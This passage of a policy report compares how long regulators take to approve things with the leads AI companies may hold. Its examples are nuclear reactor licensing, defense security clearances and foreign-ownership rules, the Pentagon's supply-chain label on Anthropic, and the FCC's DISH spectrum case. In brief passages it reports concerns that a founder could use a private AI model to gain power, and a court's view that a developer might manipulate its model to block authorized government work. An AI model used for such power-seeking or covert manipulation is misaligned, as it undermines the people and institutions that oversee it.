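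Holtec then decided, with encouragement and money from the state, to restart Palisades instead. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, found no known case of a commercial reactor generating electricity again after decommissioning had begun. By then Palisades had had the NRC's approval for more than a year, but workers still had to repair worn tubes in the steam generators.

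TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, waited 23 months for a permit to build its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. It still needs an operating license and does not expect to generate power before about 2030. In January 2026, Meta agreed to support up to eight more TerraPower reactors, so Meta appears to be planning for electricity demand well beyond the life of any one AI model.

### The 18-month deadline

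On May 23, 2025, Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep operating. The NRC may pause a deadline only if the applicant causes the delay. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The order also requires a fixed deadline for license transfers but does not specify its length.

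Trump blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of those authorized since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order leaves out other causes. The Associated Press reports that the three plants now preparing to restart closed early largely because their power was considered too expensive. The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were licensed in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, so construction took much longer than an 18-month review would have.

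The NRC has begun to move faster. It approved the small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). Later in 2026 it issued a construction permit for a gas-cooled reactor, its third for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). It proposed the main changes to its rules around the start of July 2026, more than four months after the deadline Trump had set for the proposal. He had wanted the final rules by November 23. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026), from the trade magazine POWER, describes the 553-page proposal as perhaps the most consequential in a generation.

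A cut from 23 months to 18 makes little difference to an AI company with a lead of a few months. It matters more to a company that expects to stay ahead for years, because it makes a large new supply of power available sooner.

### Reactors without an NRC license

The Department of Energy has long regulated its own reactors, which it used mainly for research and nuclear weapons work. In *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump extended this authority to privately developed test reactors. The legal argument is that the Atomic Energy Act exempts from licensing any reactor that a company runs under contract with the department and for the department's account. The order covers reactors that the department sufficiently controls and that "do not produce commercial electric power."

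It directed the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of having them reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Each applicant gets a team of officials who work to speed up its case and report directly to the energy secretary.

The third order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), applies directly to AI companies. The energy secretary is to use all available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors on the department's sites for purposes that include "powering AI infrastructure." The first reactor should be running within 30 months, by late November 2027. The secretary is also to start designating AI data centers at or linked to these sites as critical defense facilities, where appropriate. The Army must have a reactor running at a domestic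 base by September 30, 2028, and will regulate that reactor itself.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for data centers and power plants, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A private company that sells AI services from one of these sites could benefit from a reactor that no independent commission has licensed. The order does not settle whether such a reactor produces commercial power, which would put it under the NRC, and opponents could take that question to court.

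### Which reactors met the July 4 target

Four reactors authorized by the department reached criticality in time, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

| Reactor | Company | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 2026 | Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
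| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | July 4, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |

The department counted this as beating the goal of three, but it applied the goal loosely. Three of the four reactors were at a national laboratory, although the order had asked for reactors outside the national laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) acknowledged when it announced the result that Unity came through a successor program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

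All four tests took place at almost zero power, so the reactors produced a chain reaction but no useful electricity. But the tests came quickly. Aalo ran its test eight months after breaking ground, a third of the time TerraPower waited for permission to start.

Another reactor, Oklo's near Lockhart, Texas, went critical about a month after the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The NRC had rejected Oklo's first application, for a different reactor, in January 2022 because the company had not supplied enough safety information. The department chose the Texas project in August 2025, and the reactor was running within a year.

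Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chaired it until April 2025. No published evidence shows that these ties affected the department's choice of Oklo, and the department also chose nine other companies.

### What the faster path leaves out

The department's safety requirements are mostly in internal orders, which it can change without public comment. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR investigation, reported that officials had rewritten more than a dozen of these orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. The officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

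The cuts removed safety and security requirements as well as paperwork. Officials dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation as far below the legal limit as is reasonably achievable. They also dropped the requirement to make one engineer responsible for each critical safety system. They replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with a 23-page order that omits the detailed rules on firearms training and guards' working hours.

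About 30 department experts and a dozen borrowed from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or roughly four people per design. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department published the new orders about a month after Brumfiel's report. By then Antares and Radiant had passed an important stage of their safety reviews.

The department said it was maintaining safety and security standards while speeding up its reviews. Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear energy office under President Biden, told Brumfiel that the radiation principle was worth reconsidering because regulators had often applied it too strictly, but she objected mainly to the secrecy. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired in 2025, doubted that shorter rules would save time, because companies would find it harder to know how to comply.

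A lighter review is easier to defend for a brief test at almost zero power, which creates little radioactive material, than for a reactor that powers a data center for decades. But a safety decision that officials made for a test without a public hearing could carry over into a commercial license. Trump told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from federal demonstrations, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026).

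Authorization by the department also weakens the check on owners, because the ban on foreign control applies to NRC licenses and these reactors do not have one. Officials can put similar limits into their contracts with a company, but the public cannot know whether they did without seeing the contracts.

### What AI can speed up

AI companies may also shorten licensing by supplying software that writes the documents. In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate the engineering and safety reports that go into nuclear license applications. Microsoft is itself waiting for power from Crane.

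In a trial, the start-up Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to turn a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC application. The Department of Energy reports that the 208-page document took one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. The tool also identified missing information.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the trial covered only chapter 5 of an application. An expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document," a first version that engineers would still have to check and correct. The four to six weeks are the department's estimate of the usual time, not a measurement of a team doing the same task alongside the AI. Even so, the saving is large enough that careful checking would probably not use it up.

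NRC staff also use an AI tool, SimplifAI. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes it as supporting professional judgment without replacing it. The tool works from selected documents and prepared prompts, so that reviewers can trace its answers. A power uprate lets an existing reactor produce more electricity, which makes it one of the quicker ways to get more nuclear power for data centers. But the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026) that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back."

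These tools can shorten only part of the process.

| Step | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Drafting the application | Cut weeks to about a day for one chapter, before checking |
| Finding gaps before filing | Catch omissions that would otherwise lead to questions or a rejection |
| Searching earlier reviews and technical documents | Save reviewers time |
| Questions between the NRC and the applicant | Speed up the writing, but not new tests or calculations that need laboratory data |
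| Public comment periods | Nothing, where law or regulation fixes their length |
| Hearings | Help to prepare, but the parties still need notice and time to respond |
| Inspections | Help with records, but inspectors have to visit the plant |
| Construction and repairs | Help with planning, but crews still have to do the work |

If a review takes T months and AI speeds up a share s of it by a factor of k, the new length is T × (1 − s + s/k) months. If T is 23 months, as for TerraPower, and AI does 40 percent of the work ten times faster, the review still takes about 15 months. Even if that 40 percent took no time, almost 14 months would remain. The 40 percent is an assumption, but the steps that AI cannot speed up set a minimum length, however good the model is.

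Faster drafting like Everstar's lets a company file its application earlier, but doesn't by itself shorten the NRC's review. A more complete application may lead to fewer questions. An AI company with a private lead could use its strongest model to draft its application and answer the NRC's questions, while the reviewers relied on a weaker one. If applicants can produce hundreds of pages a day, the number of NRC engineers available to check them could become the main limit on speed. Trump's order requires the NRC to cut staff as it reorganizes, although it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow.

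## Security clearances: SpaceX, its offshore investors and the AI companies

A company can apply for a nuclear license on its own, but a government customer or an already cleared contractor has to request permission for it to handle military secrets. Officials call this permission a facility clearance, although it belongs to the company and not to a building. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides most cases. It covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

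### From sponsor to clearance

The sponsor must show that the company needs classified information for a contract or a bid. Newcomers struggle to find a sponsor, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, collected its evidence mainly from contractors. Some said that government contracting officers were too busy to sponsor anyone or did not know how. Newcomers then depend on large contractors to sponsor them. Small companies complained that these sponsors took part of the profit and could get access to their proprietary information. The rules therefore give established companies some of the control over entry to their industry that Stigler said they wanted.

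Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send its forms, according to Jones's July 2026 guide, *Getting a Facility Clearance*. The forms include a chart of every company between the applicant and its ultimate owner, a list of key managers, and a declaration of foreign interests. The February 2026 version of the declaration has nine questions, and a single "yes" opens a review, Jones explains in *FOCI and the SF-328*.

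By day 45, the key managers must submit fingerprints and requests for investigation. At a minimum, the senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats need clearances at the same level as the company's, though one person may hold more than one of these posts. Investigators look into each candidate's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts, a much deeper check than a bank regulator's.

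DCSA decides which other directors and owners need a clearance. The company can formally exclude the rest from classified information, if DCSA agrees. A majority shareholder could therefore own a cleared company without passing an investigation.

The clearance makes a company eligible to see secrets. Storing them on its own premises takes a separate approval.

### How long it takes

DCSA publishes no average processing time for facility clearances. Jones notes that it says on its website that it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." ISI estimates an average of 120 to 180 days or more, but it is developing software to prepare the applications, so it benefits when the process looks slow.

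The averages for people are better. DCSA presented the latest ones to an advisory committee after the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

These figures suggest that a new company whose managers send in their requests on day 45 would get a Top Secret clearance on day 268 (45 + 97 + 126) and a Secret one on day 221, if the investigation and decision take the average time. Both waits are longer than the AI leads measured so far. ISI's shorter range probably reflects companies whose managers already had clearances. DCSA can also grant a temporary clearance at its discretion.

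Official statistics can make the wait look much shorter. In its report for the same quarter, the government's Performance Accountability Council gives 60 days for investigations into high-risk posts, which include Top Secret, down from 157. That figure covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases. If the two groups of cases were alike, the slowest tenth would have to average 430 days to bring the overall average up to 97 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430). The groups differ, since the 60 days also cover government employees, so the calculation only illustrates how much slow cases can raise the average. An AI company's founder with investors and business contacts in many countries is more likely than most to be among the slow cases. Older figures are even less reliable, because GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate.

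Other steps can add to the wait. Reviewing a company's foreign ownership and putting remedies in place commonly takes 40 weeks or more, according to MITRE. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the advisory committee of officials and contractors, an industry member complained that approval of secure premises took 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC 2026).

Few applicants are ultimately denied a clearance. A Pentagon official told the same meeting that 98 percent of individuals' applications and reinvestigations end favorably. DCSA sent back 67 percent of facility clearance packages, but it did so because something was missing or incomplete. As with bank charters, these figures leave out people who were deterred from applying.

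### What foreign owners give up

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get a clearance until it accepts a remedy. Corporate Compliance Insights lists five remedies, from mildest to strictest. The conditions below come mainly from the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* and the National Law Review's *Foreign Buyers Do Make a Difference*.

| Remedy | When it applies | What the foreign owner keeps |
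|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director | Its shares and votes, but no access to secrets |
| Security control agreement | The owner does not control the company but may name a director | A seat on the board |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Board seats and a direct voice in the business, but no access to secrets |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | The profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger |
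| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | The same, and legal title to the shares |

A company under a special security agreement may need a separate government finding before it can see the most sensitive material, though Congress has exempted some companies whose owners are from close allies. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems does classified work under such an agreement.

The last two remedies exclude the owner from daily management. Three cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares and run the company. Under a voting trust, they also receive legal title to the shares, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. The company must be able to operate as a business independent of its owner.

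A proxy agreement is much stronger than the passivity commitments that World Liberty's investors signed, because DCSA approves the people who hold the votes. But it works only against an owner DCSA knows about, so it would not have stopped BCCI, which was missing from the regulators' list of First American's owners.

FOCI remedies also deal only with foreigners, so they would not cover an American founder's attempt to use a private AI model to gain power at home. Investigators would examine the founder's honesty and foreign ties, but no part of the clearance process assesses whether one person would have too much power over the military's AI.

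### When a cleared company is sold

A cleared company that begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer must notify DCSA and propose a remedy. Without an acceptable remedy, DCSA can invalidate the clearance. The company then gets no new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

When an American buyer acquires a cleared contractor, the contractor must report the change, but DCSA does not approve the sale in advance. This resembles the CFTC's notice rule for futures exchanges. The new parent must get its own clearance or be formally excluded from access to classified information. An AI company that bought a small cleared contractor could therefore own a cleared business on the day the deal closed. The AI company's own engineers could not see classified information, but the contractor's cleared staff could use the company's model on secret systems if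 a customer wanted it.

DCSA may also be slow to learn who owns a company. Contractors told MITRE that approval of a reported change took from a few days to more than a year, and that they could not report another change in the meantime. Some delayed reports so they could send several changes together. Companies must report significant foreign changes within 30 days, and industry has asked for more time.

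### Musk's reports to the government

SpaceX launches many of the military's satellites, and Elon Musk holds a Top Secret clearance. People with clearances must report foreign travel and certain contacts with foreigners. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's inspector general, the Air Force and the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security were reviewing whether Musk and SpaceX had complied with these rules. According to the newspaper's sources, Musk and SpaceX had repeatedly failed since at least 2021 to report some details of his travel and meetings with foreign leaders. The Air Force had also refused him a higher level of access. Musk responded on his social network, X, that "deep state traitors" were coming after him.

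The Wall Street Journal reported the same week that SpaceX's lawyers had advised its executives not to seek higher access for Musk, because officials would ask about his drug use and foreign contacts. About 400 SpaceX employees had such access. If the report is correct, the company could do the government's most secret work while its controlling owner avoided those questions.

Insiders described reviews and missing reports, but their accounts do not establish that Musk broke the law. None of the three offices appears to have published its findings. In January 2025 President Trump took office, dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general, and made Musk a senior adviser. No public evidence shows that these changes ended the reviews, but officials now had to judge a man with direct access to the president.

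### SpaceX's offshore investors

Testimony about SpaceX's Chinese investors emerged from a private lawsuit in Delaware. In 2021 Leo, a Chinese company, agreed to put $50 million into a fund that would hold SpaceX shares and was run by Iqbaljit Kahlon, an American financier. Leo announced the deal to its shareholders, and the news reached the press. SpaceX then had the deal canceled, and Leo sued Kahlon.

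ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported on the court records in March 2025. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy on investors from countries the United States considers adversaries. He said it asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean money, because such owners could make government contracts harder to win. But ProPublica found testimony that SpaceX accepted Chinese investors if their money came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore center. In October 2025 ProPublica reported that Kahlon had testified that SpaceX "obviously" had Chinese investors, some of them directly on its list of shareholders.

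SpaceX nearly took Leo's money through a fund, and Johnsen and Kahlon described the company's practice under oath. It is unknown how much of the company Chinese investors own or whether any of them ever received sensitive information. SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions, so Johnsen's testimony is the fullest public account from the company. No law forbids Chinese investors from owning a small stake in a cleared contractor.

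The rules may not have required SpaceX to declare such investors. For many years, applicants had to declare a foreign holding of 5 percent or more of any class of shares. SpaceX was worth about $100 billion in late 2021, so Leo's $50 million would have bought about 0.05 percent. A hundred unrelated investors of that size could together own 5 percent without any of them reaching the threshold. Investors who buy through an offshore fund are even harder to find, because the company's share register shows only the fund. DCSA may know more than the public, since a company's declaration is confidential.

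### Contractors that hid their owners

Most companies that sell to the Pentagon have no clearance and never fill in the declaration of foreign interests. In November 2019 GAO published a study of 32 court cases and settlements involving Pentagon contractors that had concealed who owned or controlled them. Some owners used several companies to fake competition and raise prices. Others won contracts reserved for groups they did not belong to, such as small businesses run by disabled veterans.

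In the most dangerous cases, a foreign manufacturer operated through an American company. One of these operations sent sensitive military data abroad and supplied defective parts that led the Air Force to ground at least 47 fighter aircraft. The 32 cases, like BCCI's known purchases, include only the hidden owners who were found. GAO recommended that the Pentagon include hidden ownership in its assessment of fraud risks, and the Pentagon agreed.

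Less than a month later, Congress passed a broader remedy, Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. It directs the Pentagon to make contractors and subcontractors on contracts above $5 million disclose their beneficial owners and any FOCI, whether or not the work is classified. It exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides a particular purchase is risky. AI models sold as ordinary commercial services could therefore be exempt.

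The requirement apparently had not taken effect by spring 2026, more than six years after Congress passed it. MITRE wrote in December 2025 that the Pentagon was still preparing to implement it and that companies disagreed about how to apply the $5 million threshold. At the March meeting, contractors were still asking to be consulted about the software for it. DCSA has hired staff to prepare, but its existing reviews of foreign ownership take most of a year.

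### How AI companies entered classified work

Anthropic reached classified systems through partners, so it didn't first have to build its own secure facilities. In November 2024 it announced that Palantir would offer Anthropic's Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud, in an environment the Pentagon had already authorized for secret information. World Liberty had similarly used a licensed partner to issue its stablecoin.

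In 2024 Google won authorization to run an isolated version of its own cloud for secret and top secret data, and it could then offer its Gemini models there. Both approaches save time because much of the slow work, such as approving premises and networks, was finished before the model existed.

In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it pressed them to allow any lawful use of their models, including on classified systems. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted those terms for its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX had just bought xAI, so Grok now belonged to an experienced cleared contractor. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems a few days later, and The Information reported one with Google in April.

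OpenAI said that its agreement barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or to control weapons independently, and that its cleared engineers would be involved. It revised the wording on surveillance within days, after critics argued that the limits merely repeated existing law.

Outsiders cannot easily check which AI companies hold their own facility clearances or how long they waited for them. Less is public about who has passed this review than about who owns a small hedge fund adviser. DCSA does not publish a list of cleared companies, and a company may not use its clearance for advertising.

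### Anthropic and the supply-chain label

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's new terms. It had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
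|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth tells Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept it by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a significant supply-chain risk |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the notice by email |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders Claude's removal from its systems within 180 days |

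The Pentagon went from the ultimatum to the removal order in ten days, while an employee waits an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. It did not need to act against anyone's clearance. DCSA seldom cuts off access through clearances. Jones reports that it invalidated 24 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and revoked none. The supply-chain label also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that officials more often apply the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

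Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

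Differences in the wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

The Pentagon has reason to worry about depending on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. Anthropic told the courts that it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems. That addresses the concern about a sudden shutdown, but not the concern about later versions, which only Anthropic can build and the Pentagon cannot fully inspect. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. If the Pentagon disliked them, it could have ended the contract and bought another model without also barring its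 contractors from using Claude.

The Pentagon could remove Claude because xAI and OpenAI were ready to supply replacements. Removing Grok could be harder if, as xAI has reportedly argued, the military already relies on it for targeting.

The government can also use its control over access to remove limits on its own conduct. Anthropic lost its access because it would not drop two restrictions, one of which protected Americans from surveillance. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives, because a leader whose military AI follows every order needs fewer people to cooperate. A license that lets the state restrain an AI company does not reduce that danger and may increase it.

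Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

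The exclusion was apparently still in force in early December 2026. The first appeal alone took 203 days from the removal order, longer than most AI leads measured so far.

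## DISH and its two small partners: who really controls a spectrum license

The Pentagon mostly relies on contractors to declare who owns them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, or spectrum, also reads some applicants' contracts with their investors. Its best-known dispute over such contracts began with an auction held from November 13, 2014 to January 29, 2015. Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won licenses that together covered the whole United States. They claimed small-business discounts of about $3.3 billion, but almost all of their money had come from DISH, a satellite television company with revenue of more than $13 billion a year. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that DISH controlled both companies. A related lawsuit was still open in mid-2026.

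### The small-business discount

In 1993 Congress let the FCC sell licenses by auction and told it to spread them among many kinds of applicants, including small businesses. The FCC does this with bidding credits, which are discounts on winning bids. In 2014 it auctioned AWS-3 licenses, which cover three bands of frequencies that mobile networks use. A company that averaged no more than $15 million in annual revenue over the previous three years could get 25 percent off, and one that averaged up to $40 million could get 15 percent off.

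A large company could exploit the FCC's auction discount for small businesses by setting up a small company to bid for it. To prevent that, the FCC adds the revenue of anyone who controls the applicant to the applicant's own. It counts both formal control, such as a majority of the votes, and control in practice (de facto control).

Applicants file a short form stating their revenue under penalty of perjury. Only winners have to file a long form with their contracts, so officials don't have to check the losers, but they find out who controls the winners only after the auction. Every bidder accepts in advance that it must pay the full price if the FCC refuses the discount.

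At the application deadline, SNR was 14 days old and Northstar was eight days old, according to Pillard (2017) in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, the first of two appeals court opinions on the dispute. Neither company had officers, directors or revenue. They won 702 of the 1,614 licenses with bids of $13.3 billion, which the discount would have cut to $10 billion.

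DISH held 85 percent of both Northstar and SNR through subsidiaries and financed about 98 percent of their bids. The two companies described its stake as non-controlling because other investors formally managed them. FCC staff had earlier granted discounts to two small companies, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS, in which large phone companies also held 85 percent. Northstar and SNR copied many of their contract terms from those two.

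### Section 310(d) and the test for control

Control matters even when a license holder has not asked for a discount. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act forbids anyone to transfer a license, or control of a company that holds one, without the FCC's consent, which the FCC can give only if it finds that the transfer would serve the public interest. The rule covers indirect transfers, so a buyer of a license holder's parent company also needs consent. Polymarket, by contrast, needed no consent to buy the parent of a licensed exchange. AT&T had to apply when it bought the satellite broadcaster DIRECTV, and the FCC decided the case, *Applications of AT&T Inc. and DIRECTV*, in July 2015, 14 months after the companies announced the deal.

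Section 310(d) does not define control. In 1963, in a notice called *Intermountain Microwave*, the FCC listed six questions for deciding who controls a license holder in practice:

- who controls its daily operations;
- who hires, supervises and dismisses its employees;
- whether it has unrestricted use of its facilities and equipment;
- who pays its costs;
- who receives its revenue and profits;
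- who makes and carries out its policy decisions.

The FCC uses the same questions to decide whose revenue counts toward a small-business discount. It weighs the answers together, case by case. An investor may have a say in a few major decisions, such as issuing stock or selling the company's main assets, without being considered in control. The FCC wants to allow such investors because a small company can seldom afford a phone network on its own.

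### How the contracts answered the six questions

The contracts stated in general terms that Northstar and SNR were in charge. According to Pillard, the FCC looked past these statements to the specific terms, and the answers to all six questions indicated that DISH was in control.

DISH ran the two companies' daily operations under a management agreement that covered engineering, tower construction, marketing, record keeping and contract negotiations. The companies would operate under DISH's trademark and pay royalties for it. To replace DISH as manager, they had to either prove a serious breach of contract in arbitration or give 12 months' notice and repay billions of dollars in loans at a higher interest rate.

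The contracts gave the companies "ultimate control" over personnel but small budgets for salaries. The companies needed DISH's permission to pay anyone more than $200,000 a year, which in effect let DISH veto the hiring of any senior executive. DISH also chose the systems manager, who would be its contact at each company.

Under the contracts, the two small companies had "unfettered use" of facilities but could not offer any service incompatible with DISH's own network. DISH had not yet chosen its technology, so neither company could safely start building. The court accepted this point but called the FCC's reasoning relatively thin, because small carriers normally have to match a larger partner's equipment.

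The evidence on costs and profits was much stronger. Apart from DISH's loans, each company could borrow no more than $25 million, which is very little for a national network. The owners would share profits in proportion to their stakes, but only after the companies repaid DISH's loans, so the other owners were unlikely to receive any profit for years.

DISH also made the main policy decisions, including which technology to use, when to build, how to bid and when the owners could sell.

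### The exit and the bids

The FCC gave great weight to how the partnership would end. The loans came due after seven years, probably before either company could build a network and earn enough to repay them. For the first ten years, DISH could block a sale to anyone else. But at the end of the fifth year, each company had 30 days to make DISH buy out its other owners at a guaranteed profit. That was also the earliest a small business could sell to a large one without a penalty under the FCC's rules. In 1994 the FCC had described an almost identical arrangement as one that might amount to giving up control.

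The bidding also supported the conclusion that DISH controlled both companies. In round 238, SNR withdrew a bid that had led since round 77 and had to pay $11 million for withdrawing it. In the next round, Northstar took the lead for the same license with a bid $11 million lower. SNR's other owners lost money, but the two companies together broke even. Independent competitors would have had no reason to do this, and the court found nothing in the record, such as a joint business, that could explain it except DISH's control.

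### Two refusals

The FCC refused the discounts on August 18, 2015, a date given by the Phoenix Center (2016), a think tank that supported the companies in court. The decision came 340 days after the short forms and 186 days after the date on Northstar's long form, both longer than any AI lead measured so far. The vote was unanimous, according to Next TV's *FCC Releases Text of Dish DE Decision*, and one commissioner wanted the government to keep investigating DISH.

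The FCC also found that the companies had disclosed their ownership and agreements, and had misunderstood the rules without trying to mislead anyone, so it let them keep any license they paid for in full. They kept most and gave up the rest. They initially paid about $516 million in default payments and would owe more if those licenses later sold for less.

If the $516 million was 15 percent of the abandoned bids, as the auction's penalty rule suggests, those bids came to about $3.4 billion. The companies would then have paid about $9.9 billion for the licenses they kept. The default payments would bring their total to about $10.4 billion, more than the $10 billion they had expected to pay for all 702 licenses.

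Northstar and SNR appealed. In August 2017 the court upheld the finding that DISH controlled them, and rejected their argument that the FCC had to follow its staff's earlier decisions on Denali and Salmon. The staff had approved both without publishing reasons, and their terms were different from Northstar's and SNR's. Denali, for example, needed a network only around Chicago and had 14 years to repay its loans.

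But the court also held that the FCC had not given fair warning that it would refuse the discounts without letting the companies fix their contracts first. The FCC objected that bidders would have little reason to obey the rules if they could negotiate after being caught. The figures partly support that objection. A successful claim was worth $3.3 billion, while a failed one cost $516 million in default payments. Ignoring legal fees and the risk of further payments, a company with even a 14 percent chance of success would gain on average from trying.

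The companies filed new contracts in June 2018. The second appeals court opinion, *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett 2022), describes the changes and how the FCC judged them in November 2020.

| Question | The 2018 contracts | The FCC's finding in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | Ended DISH's management agreements but kept business plans written under its supervision | Not fully resolved |
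| Hiring | Let the companies set pay and choose staff | Resolved |
| Facilities | Removed DISH's say over technology | Resolved |
| Costs | Removed the fixed limit on unsecured debt but let DISH veto any significant borrowing | DISH still dominant |
| Profits | Cut each company's debt to $500 million, in exchange for preferred shares that paid DISH at least 8 percent a year | DISH still dominant |
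| Policy decisions | Reduced DISH's vetoes but added one over leasing spectrum | DISH still dominant |

The companies had fixed the most visible terms, such as who managed the business, but left DISH in control of the finances. The FCC called the new rights "mere fig leaves." The small partners' freedom to hire was of little use when they still needed DISH's permission to borrow or to lease out their spectrum.

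The new contracts also kept the pressure on both companies to sell. Each could now make DISH buy it at a guaranteed profit during two 90-day periods, in 2020 and 2021. Neither had taken any steps to earn money from its spectrum, but in 2021 each had to offer service to 40 percent of the people in its license areas or face an earlier deadline for reaching 75 percent.

The similarity of the two new contracts was another clue. Northstar had borrowed almost $2 billion more than SNR, but both ended up owing DISH exactly $500 million.

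The court upheld the second refusal on June 21, 2022. It disagreed with the FCC that the old business plans still bound the companies, but found the other evidence sufficient. By then, the companies' owners had moved to sell to DISH, as the FCC had predicted. DISH acquired all but 3 percent of Northstar's common shares in late 2020, and SNR's other owners exercised their right to sell to DISH in 2021. The sales alone do not prove that DISH had control, because independent owners might also have accepted a generous offer. But the FCC had argued that the contracts left the owners no realistic alternative.

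The FCC's decisions made DISH's partners pay the full price, but did not prevent DISH from acquiring the licenses they paid for. A formal takeover still required the FCC's consent under Section 310(d), but the FCC would then have been reviewing a transfer to an investor that it believed had been in control since 2014.

### The whistleblower suit

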